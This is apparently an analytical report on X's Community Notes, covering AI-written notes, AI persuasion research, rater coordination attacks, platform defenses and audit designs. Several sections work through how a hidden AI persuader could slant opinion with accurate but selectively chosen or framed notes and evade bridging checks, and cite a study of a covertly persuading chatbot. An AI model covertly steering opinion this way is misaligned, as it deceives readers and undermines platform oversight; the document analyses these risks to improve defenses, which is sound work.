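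The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) expected AI writers to produce more notes, faster, but they worried about factual errors and wanted people to review the notes. Since February 2026, X has tried one form of human review called "collaborative notes", in which Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 pieces of feedback in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

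Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context. Bridging scores rose most after revisions that incorporated a challenge to the draft's main claim. This is some evidence that raters' approval depends on substance as well as tone, but the analysis covered only 285 revisions and nobody verified that the challenges were correct. Collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

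## Whether text approved by both sides can steer opinion

AI systems can get large numbers of notes approved, but approval shows only that raters found each note helpful. A persuader also wants to move readers toward an opinion it has chosen. It can do this only if raters approve notes that carry its slant and those notes change readers' minds. Researchers have studied how well AI changes minds far more than whether raters approve slanted notes.

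### What bridging rules out and what it leaves open

Bridging filters out most openly partisan notes and most claims that one side can easily refute. But raters judge each note by what it says about a single post. The persuader still decides which posts to correct, which facts to mention and how to present them.

Suppose unemployment in a state was 6% when the governor took office, rose to 9% in a recession and is now 5%. A post gives the current rate as 8%. One accurate note could correct the figure and add that unemployment has fallen four points since the recession. Another could correct it and add that unemployment has fallen only one point since the governor took office. A persuader could use the less flattering comparison for one party's governors and the more flattering one for the other's, without writing anything false.

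Some raters would notice the slant, but a slanted note can still pass. With raters at −0.5 and +0.5 and a baseline of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, a note that averages 0.9 on one side and 0.6 on the other has an i_n of 0.55 and an f_n of 0.3, and passes comfortably. The limit on f_n applies to each note separately, so a hundred notes that all lean 0.3 in the same direction pass as easily as a hundred whose leanings cancel out.

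A persuader can also rely on assumptions that both sides share. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of some people on the left and right sharing a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Text that takes the prejudice for granted could bridge the two groups. Other shared assumptions are less offensive and harder to spot. If both sides judge economic policy by growth, notes that always cite growth figures will look neutral, although they favor policies that raise growth. Unlike a shared misconception, such an assumption doesn't have to appear in the text, so raters may have no sentence to dispute.

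Finally, a persuader can shift opinion gradually. Raters compare a text with what they already believe, so a claim that would fail today might pass after earlier texts have shifted opinion a little. This works only if the small shifts last long enough to add up.

### Nine corrections on one side, three on the other

Choosing which posts to correct is probably the safest method for a persuader, because no individual note has to be slanted. Suppose 20 misleading posts are circulating, 10 that favor the government and 10 that favor the opposition. A writer places accurate, well-sourced notes on nine of the pro-government posts and three of the pro-opposition posts. Raters on both sides approve all 12 notes on their merits, but pro-government posts get corrected three times as often as pro-opposition posts.

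The bridging score can't reflect this imbalance, because the program calculates it from ratings of whether each note helps readers of a particular post. The seven pro-opposition posts that the writer ignored have no notes from that writer to rate, so they don't affect the score. A rater who noticed the pattern could protest only by marking down an accurate note, which would leave one more misleading post uncorrected.

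Selective coverage also doesn't lower the persuader's approval. In the selection model described earlier, a persuader could need hundreds of drafts to get a misleading claim published. With selective coverage, every claim is accurate, and the persuader only has to stay silent about some posts. The main weakness of this strategy is that other people can still correct those posts.

A reader who saw the 12 notes and assumed that coverage was even would infer that three quarters of the misleading posts came from the government's side, when the true share is half. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, cite research which found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Notes may likewise make the seven misleading posts that didn't receive one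 seem more credible.

Counting the published notes doesn't settle whether the writer was unfair, because the same count could come from even-handed coverage:

| | Favoring the government | Favoring the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Published notes | 9 | 3 |
| Misleading posts, if evenly split | 10 | 10 |
| Share corrected | 90% | 30% |
| Misleading posts, if unevenly split | 15 | 5 |
| Share corrected | 60% | 60% |

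If the posts were evenly split and the writer had picked 12 at random, a result at least as lopsided as nine to three would occur only about 2% of the time. But that calculation requires a list of all the misleading posts, including those nobody wrote a note about.

The same difficulty arises with real notes. In *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analyzed 218,382 English-language notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans had written two thirds of the posts flagged as misleading. The researchers attribute the gap to Republicans sharing more misinformation rather than to biased raters. Their evidence is that raters found 10% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democrats' posts. If partisan writers had been harassing Republicans with weak notes, one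 would expect fewer of those notes to survive bridging.

This is reasonable evidence that the raters were not the cause, but it can't show how many misleading posts from each party went without any proposed note. Research on professional fact-checkers has the same limit. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that the false statements fact-checkers select are more often pro-Republican, but cautioned that this doesn't necessarily imply bias. A complete list of posts would also be hard to compile afterward. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that people are more likely to delete a post once it has a Helpful note, so the remaining posts are a skewed sample.

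An AI writer could also develop a slant that nobody intended. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites evidence that contributors more often write notes on Republicans' posts, while users more often request notes on Democrats' posts. Since AI writers work from these requests, they may correct a different mix of posts than volunteers do. The net effect is unclear, because *Request a Note* (2025) reports that once someone had requested a note, Republicans' posts were more likely than Democrats' to receive one.

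### How much AI can change political opinions

In the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, models substantially changed people's political opinions within minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

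The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. The most effective rhetorical strategy was telling models to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

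The same methods often made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information and 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This resembles the simulated jury in Supernotes, except that it selected for changed opinions instead of approval. With open-source models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

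The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Honest campaigners may therefore lose little by being accurate. The result is less reassuring for bridging, because a persuader could drop every claim that raters might refute and keep most of its influence.

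In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its advantage disappeared. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

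These effects faded, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. An experiment showing that notes had shifted opinion would therefore be weak evidence of their effect on turnout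 or other political behavior.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more covert approach. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot.

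Eight weeks of this treatment shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Its effect on a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment was 1 percentage point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among participants who had used the ordinary chatbot, one open conversation at the end of the study shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points.

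The hidden campaign had little effect partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the treatment group never encountered a mention. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the assigned argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded.

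This is the best available test of a patient persuader, and it counts against the idea that small steps quickly add up. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, though an effect this small would be hard to track from week to week. The treatment also made people somewhat more likely to describe the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it, even though the researchers had told the chatbot to avoid arousing suspicion.

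Whether small steps could add up over time depends on how much of each one lasts. If 40% of an effect survives each month and a persuader repeats the exposure monthly, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one exposure. The follow-up after five to ten months suggests that effects don't fade at such a steady rate, since about 14% of the effect remained when almost none would have at 40% a month. If that 14% were permanent and the effects simply added up, ten exposures would leave behind 1.4 times the immediate effect of one, so a persuader would need many exposures to produce a large lasting effect.

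### What carries over to short public text

A note on X is limited to 280 characters, about 45 words, and can't respond to a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the effect of the second limit by showing some participants a 200-word message instead of a conversation. The message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with 10 for a conversation with the same model. So static text keeps much of the effect, at least when people read it closely. Writing one text for everyone should reduce the effect only slightly, since personalization added little.

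The shorter length probably matters more. Persuasive effects were largest when AI supplied many facts, and a note has room for only two or three. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, close to the length of a note, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The bridging requirement reduces a persuader's influence further. The AI models in these experiments argued for one side of an issue, and many people on the other side would presumably not have approved of such text. A persuader on Community Notes would have to leave out open argument and rely on selection and framing. No published experiment seems to have measured how much influence such text would still have. X's own surveys of note readers covered belief in a post's claim, not views of a party or policy.

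Notes do have advantages over a chatbot. They appear under posts that people are already reading, so the persuader doesn't have to wait for someone to raise the subject. They can also reach far more people. A note that changed the mind of one reader in 1,000 would change 50,000 minds if 50 million people read it. A chatbot that persuaded one user in ten would need 500,000 willing users to match that.

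A single approved note is therefore likely to shift someone's politics by much less than the 7 points found for a 200-word argument. The hidden chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations is a better guide, though it comes from private conversations about one policy. Velez and colleagues note that effects of that size could still matter in a close election.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

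A persuader might hope to do better with a whole feed than with single notes. The best evidence on what a changed feed can do comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, they used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept each platform's usual ranking, and the other participants each got one of five alternatives.

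One alternative, Diverse Approval, is close to bridging-based ranking. It replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. Another promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and a third also demoted insults and outrage. The remaining two added news from credible, ideologically varied sources or showed posts that challenged political stereotypes.

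Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the opposing one, by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the difference shrank by about 1.5 points, enough to reverse roughly two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy toward the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly less positive experiences on the platforms.

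The alternative that added news and the one that combined constructive posts with less outrage were the only two that individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization. Diverse Approval did not, although its estimate was in the same direction. The study therefore supports changing feeds in general more strongly than it supports selecting posts by predicted cross-party approval.

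The small effects suggest that rearranging existing posts moves political attitudes only slightly, even over several months. But the extension worked only on computers, so participants could still see ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because people who post for a living would adapt to the new incentives.

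A study of persuaders would need to include posts written to score well under the algorithms. In this experiment, the algorithms chose among posts that people had written for other reasons. The researchers also wanted to reduce hostility between parties, whereas a persuader would concentrate on one policy or candidate. A modest effect on feelings about parties doesn't show whether the effect on a narrower target would be larger.

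### Whether accurate information can be manipulative

If a persuader shifts opinion using only accurate notes that both sides find helpful, one could object that readers are simply learning. A voter who finds out that a jobs figure is misleading, and thinks less of the administration that published it, has responded sensibly to a fact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion might leave citizens better informed, provided the AI is accurate. They argue that it should be compared with existing political advocacy, much of which is selective or misleading. A persuader that publishes only accurate notes compares well by that standard.

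Bridging systems themselves also influence people. Ovadya and Thorburn report the criticism that bridging tries to influence a population and may not be able to do so without unwanted manipulation. They reply that a similar argument might apply to any system that allocates attention. If so, influence alone doesn't distinguish a persuader from a newspaper editor or a feed designer.

A hidden goal does not make an accurate note false, so the objection is convincing as long as readers draw conclusions only from what each note states. But readers also draw conclusions from what they don't see. People reading a campaign advertisement know that the campaign has left out the other side's best facts, while people reading a note know that readers with differing views approved it and have no reason to suspect that anyone chose the subject with a purpose. A useful test is whether a reasonable reader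 would change their conclusion on learning how the writer selected its posts. Such a reader would still conclude that a particular jobs figure is misleading, but would no longer conclude that one party misleads people three times as often as the other.

The twenty-post example fails this test. Readers learn something true from each note, but the notes together support a false belief about the two sides. The objection is therefore a defense of the individual notes, but not of the campaign as a whole.

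But human writers are selective too. Volunteers often choose to correct their political opponents, and nobody considers the program manipulative for that reason. With many writers, though, different leanings partly cancel out. Suppose each writer's choice of posts leans toward one side or the other by a random amount, typically 20 percentage points. If 100 independent writers contribute equally, their combined notes typically lean by only about 2 points. If one writer produces half of the notes and the other 99 share the rest, the typical lean rises to about 10 points. X's own AI writer already produces more than half of published notes, so a slant in its choice of posts, deliberate or not, would have little to offset it.

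By this reasoning, an honest AI writer with an accidental slant could mislead readers as much as a persuader. The persuader is still more dangerous, because a developer who learned of an accidental slant would probably try to correct it, while a persuader would have a reason to move its own slant to subjects that nobody was checking.

### Whether bridging favors moderate positions

Some critics think bridging has a political slant even when nobody tries to manipulate it. The argument is clearest for a feed that ranks opinions. Suppose people's views on an issue run from 0 to 10, with one group at 3 and another at 7, and people approve of any statement within two points of their own view. Only a statement at 5 wins both groups' approval. If the groups later move to 5 and 9, only a statement at 7 does. The ranking favors whatever lies between the groups at the time, and a proposal further along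 the scale than both groups gets no help, however good the arguments for it.

Movements for social change often start out unpopular with both sides. If both main parties opposed giving women the vote, a call for women's suffrage would score badly with both. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that rewarding bridging content can conflict with dissent and protest. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge a related argument that even destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change, so reducing it could hinder that change.

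They also reply that diverse approval doesn't require agreement, because people can react positively to a thoughtful post they disagree with. This is true in principle, but how often it happens depends on the raters. On Community Notes, raters' viewpoints affect their ratings strongly enough that the scoring model has to correct for them.

The rules on who may write can add to the advantage of established views. New contributors on X have to rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they can write their own, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). This keeps out careless and hostile users but also makes it harder for people with unusual views to participate. Established sources also do well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes citing professional fact-checkers in the United States reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time,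 compared with about a tenth of notes overall. Those notes may simply be better, so the figure is weak evidence of bias.

In a feed, a low score means fewer people see a divisive post, but in Community Notes it withholds the correction and leaves the post in place, which can benefit whoever made the divisive claim. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes and found that the axis of disagreement X infers closely follows the main political divide in each of 13 countries. Notes about recent elections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany were less likely to appear than other notes. They conclude that the system under-moderates polarizing content by design, since its thresholds and penalties determine how much of that content goes without a note.

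ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* concludes, much as DiResta does, that the features that make Community Notes credible also limit it on polarizing subjects. *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* reports that the Los Angeles vote-count rumor went without a note even after a prosecutor aligned with Donald Trump's movement had publicly refuted it.

These built-in tendencies make a persuader harder to identify. Someone who wanted to protect an established policy, or to keep a divisive claim free of corrections, could rely on the ranking for much of that effect. An observer who found that published notes favored that outcome would still have to show that the effect was larger than bridging produces on its own.

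## Protecting the raters from coordination and shared influence

If a persuader corrects only one side's posts, other writers can still add notes correcting the other side's. The persuader could keep those notes from appearing by interfering with the ratings. Earlier sections mostly assumed that raters are honest and judge for themselves, and a bridging score means little without such raters.

### What independence contributes

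Suppose 50 people rate a note. If they judge separately, one person's mistake says little about the next person's, and the mistakes tend to cancel out. If their mistakes are correlated, each extra rater adds less. When every pair of raters has errors with a correlation of ρ, n raters are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a ρ of 0.1, 50 raters are worth about 8.5 independent ones, and no crowd of any size is worth more than 10.

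Bridging handles correlation among like-minded raters well. Simple vote stuffing fails because the scoring formula attributes these raters' approval to their shared viewpoint. The pilot version had no such protection, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that found its contributors clustered into polarized groups.

The formula can't discount correlated ratings from opposite sides of the axis. If raters on both sides approve of a note because they have secretly agreed to, or because the same source misled them, their ratings look the same as independent agreement. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned that the assumption that a diverse and independent set of contributors will judge in good faith may not hold where someone can coordinate large numbers of accounts.

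Bridging also makes it easier to block a note than to publish one, because a note needs support from both sides and opposition from either may be enough to stop it. Many published notes pass by only a small margin. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, the notes that X had published had a median bridging score of 0.416, against a threshold of 0.40.

### Suppressing notes in simulation

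In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. They set each note's true helpfulness and slant themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X.

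When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as X's, it missed 30 to 40%, although every rater was honest and nobody was polarized. It missed more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. It also made more errors when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and fewer when they mostly rated notes from the other side. So even without cheating, the score depends on who the raters are and which notes they choose to rate.

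Truong and colleagues then had some raters mark down helpful notes that leaned in one direction. Once these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication, while other notes were almost unaffected. The share of such raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarized the raters were and whether they chose notes by slant.

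When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, without coordinating, the algorithm stopped publishing any helpful notes. X's filter for unreliable raters removes people whose ratings often disagree with the outcome. It worked when there were few hostile raters, but a larger number of them changed the outcomes enough to look reliable.

These percentages can't be converted directly into numbers of accounts. The X data that Truong and colleagues used included about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of them would be almost 58,000. But the simulation spread hostile raters at random across notes, whereas real raters choose what to rate. It also used a single axis of disagreement and focused on the core calculation and its filter, leaving out other safeguards. The study is therefore better evidence that the core algorithm can fail abruptly than of what share of hostile raters would make it fail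 on X.

Suppression was still visible in publication rates. The algorithm published about 20% of targeted notes before the suppression and 1% after, while the share of other notes it published rose slightly. A platform could watch for such a one-sided drop, but it would need to know which way each note leaned. Truong and colleagues recommend getting that information from outside the algorithm, because the algorithm's own estimates of slant can be inaccurate.

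### Suppressing notes in practice

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the program. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful, and an unusually high proportion of the notes they targeted lost Helpful status. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the five accounts.

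The group's objections were sometimes justified, and its efforts sometimes failed. Notes on a party leader's posts also attract honest opposition during an election, so the five accounts may not have caused all of the losses. The case is still good evidence that people will try to hide notes for political reasons, and some evidence that a small group can succeed.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that Telegram users tried to push notes that had reached Helpful status back out of view.

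In both cases people were trying to hide notes. Hiding notes would help a persuader who corrects selectively. If the persuader in the twenty-post example could keep other writers' notes off the seven pro-opposition posts it ignored, readers would go on believing that the government's side was more misleading.

### The defenses X uses

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, July 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found in simulations that coordinated accounts could distort the core calculation. X deployed a defense before the study was published.

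That defense relies on ratings that X has requested. Contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, so people with an interest in a note can seek it out. X also asks a sample of contributors for ratings, which gives a better idea of what other contributors think. It now recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone, and the note can't get Helpful status if the result differs too much from the ordinary score.

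A small sample gives only a rough check. If 70% of contributors would approve of a note, anything from five to nine approvals in ten requested ratings would be unsurprising. X must either tolerate fairly large differences or wait for more ratings.

X also looks for correlated raters, meaning accounts with suspicious patterns in what they rate together. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate scores without those ratings to see which notes' scores change a lot. This is the most direct way to protect the independence of the ratings. But honest volunteers who follow the same subject may also rate the same notes in the same way.

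A third safeguard requires at least four helpful ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of the axis. It keeps a note from being published when almost all the evidence comes from one side. X calls these requirements "net helpful minimums". If that means unhelpful ratings count against helpful ones on each side, the minimums would also block the earlier example note that 12 Democrats found helpful and 18 did not.

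Finally, X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters to make sure that a note doesn't depend on them. A note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. The most active raters may well be the most dedicated volunteers, and their ratings still count toward the ordinary score.

Most of these defenses guard against false approval. The checks on requested ratings, support from both sides and very active raters can only delay or withhold publication, so they don't help an accurate note that a group has rated down. Detecting correlated raters can help such a note, because dropping hostile ratings may raise its score.

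### What protection costs

Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some defenses may slow down helpful notes. Notes already arrive late; Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. A delay helps anyone protecting a misleading post, even if the note eventually appears, so a defense against false approval can also help people who want to hide notes. But as Laprevotte points out, waiting for more ratings protects the score against chance and against coordinated support that takes little effort.

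X publishes its code and ratings, which could help a manipulator but also lets outsiders find weaknesses. Truong and colleagues tested X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok gave no access to theirs. Selvam and colleagues also credit X's openness for making their work possible. Meta told the Oversight Board that it plans to publish data comparable to X's. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether its safeguards work.

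X's entry rules, which resemble Meta's, keep out throwaway accounts. But they shrink the pool of raters, and a small pool is easier to dominate. Fifty coordinated accounts are 0.5% of 10,000 raters and 10% of 500. Keeping volunteers is already a problem. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that 63% of authors who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024.

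The Oversight Board recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, which it expects AI to make easier to create and run. It also recommended initially leaving out countries where persistent obstacles to internet access would narrow the pool of raters. The Board was cautious because it had little data and had not evaluated how well the program works in the United States.

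Rules that reward reliable raters can also make raters less independent. Newcomers to X must rate in line with the eventual consensus before they can write notes, so a newcomer who doubts a popular note has a reason to rate it favorably anyway. Established raters face some of the same pressure, since their standing falls when a rating doesn't match a note's eventual status. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report how often either group gives in to this pressure.

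### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal in November 2026 tries to publish notes sooner while making them harder to suppress. It compares the ratings a note has received with those that earlier notes had when X decided to publish them. The comparison uses four measures for each side of the axis:

- the strength of support, after allowing for raters' leniency
- the strength of opposition, after the same allowance
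- the number of ratings
- the number of ratings from people far from the center

A note matches a precedent if it does at least as well on all eight measures, with opposition counting against it. The note must match at least five published notes, and no previously rejected note may do as well or better on every measure. It also needs support equivalent to at least about eight typical ratings. These conditions must still hold if either side adds one more opposing rating of the greatest weight the rule allows.

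Suppose opposition from raters on the right has a total weight of 0.4 for a note and 1.5 for its precedent, and a single rating can weigh at most 0.8. One hostile rating of that weight raises the note's total to 1.2, so the note still matches the precedent. A second raises the total to 2.0, and the note no longer matches.

Laprevotte proved that a note published this way would still meet the basic conditions after one more rating, however hostile, but it might fail them after a second. Under the same assumptions, a new supporting rating can never cause a note to lose its place, which sometimes happens under X's formula.

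The proof assumes that raters' leniency and viewpoint positions stay fixed, along with the lists of published and rejected notes. It also assumes that raters only add ratings, never changing or withdrawing old ones, and that nobody manipulates the platform's other requirements. The guarantee doesn't cover groups larger than the margin, so with the default margin of one rating, it wouldn't have covered the five accounts that Indicator found.

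Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes created between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670. The last column of the table shows the share of requested ratings that were helpful, leaving out "somewhat helpful" ones.

| Published by | Notes | Helpful share of requested ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 69,074 | 92.0% |
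| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

Among the notes that both the rule and X would have published, the rule was faster 68.7% of the time, with a median lead of 0.9 hours. Raters graded the notes that only the rule would have published about as favorably as those that only X published. These grades measure approval, not accuracy, and a replay can't show how publishing a note earlier would have changed its later ratings.

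A larger safety margin removes most of the benefit. When the rule had to tolerate two hostile ratings, it added only 8,588 notes and was slower than X.

Laprevotte also simulated coordinated accounts, using a reconstruction of X's core model that left out some of its safeguards. When the precedent rule operated alongside that model, the share of published notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%. But the share of pending notes that five accounts could get published rose from 4.0% to 17.7%, which would help persuaders who write their own notes. Requiring a note to qualify even without one of its supporting ratings would reduce this problem, but the rule would then add 19,927 notes instead of 35,945, and its median lead would shrink to about ten minutes.

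### Honest raters who ask the same assistant

Raters can lose their independence without coordinating or even knowing about one another. If many raters on both sides ask the same AI assistant whether a note is accurate, they will tend to make the same mistake when the assistant is wrong. Newspapers and party leaders also influence many raters at once, but their influence often follows the political divide, so the formula can attribute some of it to viewpoint. A mistake that both sides get from an assistant would look like agreement across the divide.

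An assistant could still improve the ratings overall. Suppose that 60% of raters on each side consult one and follow its advice, and that it catches 90% of false notes. Everyone else judges alone, and raters who don't notice an error call the note helpful. With a baseline of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.40 as before, and ignoring penalties and chance, the share of false notes that get published depends on how obvious the error is:

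| Raters who would notice the error alone | False notes published without the assistant | False notes published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 10% |
| 20% | All | 10% |

The assistant helps a lot with the subtle error in the second row. It does harm with the more obvious one, although it is right far more often than any individual rater. Half of the raters would have caught that error on their own, which was enough to block the note, but when they rely on the assistant and it misses the error, most of them are misled.

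The 10% figure also holds only if errors are accidental. A persuader could check false notes with the same assistant and submit only those it judged accurate. Nearly all of those would pass, including ones that unaided raters would have stopped. A similar problem could arise by accident if a rater checks an AI-written note with the model that wrote it, since the model may repeat its mistake.

The defenses against coordination would help little here. Contributors asked for a rating may consult the assistant as often as anyone else, so their ratings would contain the same error. Detecting correlated raters might reveal the pattern, but dropping everyone who used a popular assistant could remove a large share of the honest raters.

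It is still unclear how serious this is in practice. Truong and colleagues, Selvam and colleagues, and Laprevotte did not measure how many raters use AI assistants or whether those raters make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues warn that using language models to help people write notes might make the algorithm more vulnerable to coordination, and that the models are open to bias and manipulation. An experiment could randomly give some raters an assistant and ask all raters to judge notes with known errors. It would need to record how often raters from opposite sides miss the same error, because shared mistakes can make the group easier to fool even if the assistant makes each rater more accurate.

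## Checks that do not rely on raters' approval

Honest, independent raters can still approve a well-written note that is wrong. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the new raters miss the same error. To catch the error, a platform needs information that the bridging score lacks, such as an expert's verdict on the facts or a record of the posts that a writer didn't write notes on.

### Random audits

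In a random audit, experts check a sample of published notes without knowing their scores. The questions Singh and colleagues used to evaluate their own note-writing system would suit such an audit. Their evaluators judged factuality, which included whether the sources were credible and directly supported the claim. They separately judged completeness, or whether the note included all the necessary context. An accurate but selective note could therefore pass on factuality and fail on completeness.

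Specific questions like these seem to reveal more than a general judgment of helpfulness. When Wu and colleagues tested notes that raters had found helpful, their two checks on sources removed 25% of them. A third check, by a model trained to judge helpfulness, removed another 2%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why agreement among raters can't replace the expert. In their main example, students grade one another's essays. If the teacher rewards agreement, students who all glance at the formatting can agree as much as students who read carefully, with less effort. Gao and colleagues proved that no general scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading is always the most rewarding outcome. The teacher can instead have an assistant grade a few randomly chosen essays, reward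 students for matching the assistant on those, and give a fixed reward for the rest. Careful grading can then be a student's best choice whatever the other students do.

Community Notes raters are in a similar position, because their standing depends on agreeing with a note's eventual status. A platform could instead base part of that standing on whether raters agree with experts who audit some of the notes. Each match with an expert has to count for more if audits are rare. If checking a source raises a rater's chance of matching the expert from 60% to 90%, and experts audit 5% of notes, checking is worthwhile only if a match is worth at least 67 times the effort.

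The auditors also have to be more accurate than ordinary raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online recruits check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If auditors misjudge a fifth of accurate notes and a fifth of inaccurate ones, a program whose notes are 95% accurate will appear 77% accurate, and a ten-point fall will look like a six-point fall.

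Going by the figures from Miller and colleagues, X published about 7,000 notes in June 2026. If an expert needs an hour per note, auditing 600 notes a month would take about four people working full time.

### When scores rise and accuracy falls

Audits are most informative when the platform compares accuracy at each level of the bridging score. Suppose a platform publishes 10,000 notes in spring and 10,000 in fall, and audits a sample from each score range:

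| Bridging score | Notes in spring | Accurate in spring | Notes in fall | Accurate in fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.44 | 6,000 | 92% | 3,000 | 91% |
| 0.45–0.49 | 3,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 0.50–0.54 | 1,000 | 98% | 4,000 | 86% |

Between spring and fall, the notes' average score rises from about 0.445 to 0.475, but their overall accuracy drops from 93.5% to 88.7%. A platform that looked only at scores would wrongly conclude that the notes had improved. If each score range had stayed as accurate as it was in spring, the fall notes would have been 95.3% accurate. The highest-scoring notes in the fall are the least accurate, which suggests that writers have found a way to raise scores without being right.

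With 200 audits in each range, the drop from 98% to 86% would be far too large to attribute to chance, but the drop from 92% to 91% would be too small to detect. The platform would also have to rule out a change in the notes' subject matter, because accuracy could drop without anyone gaming the score if the fall notes dealt with harder questions.

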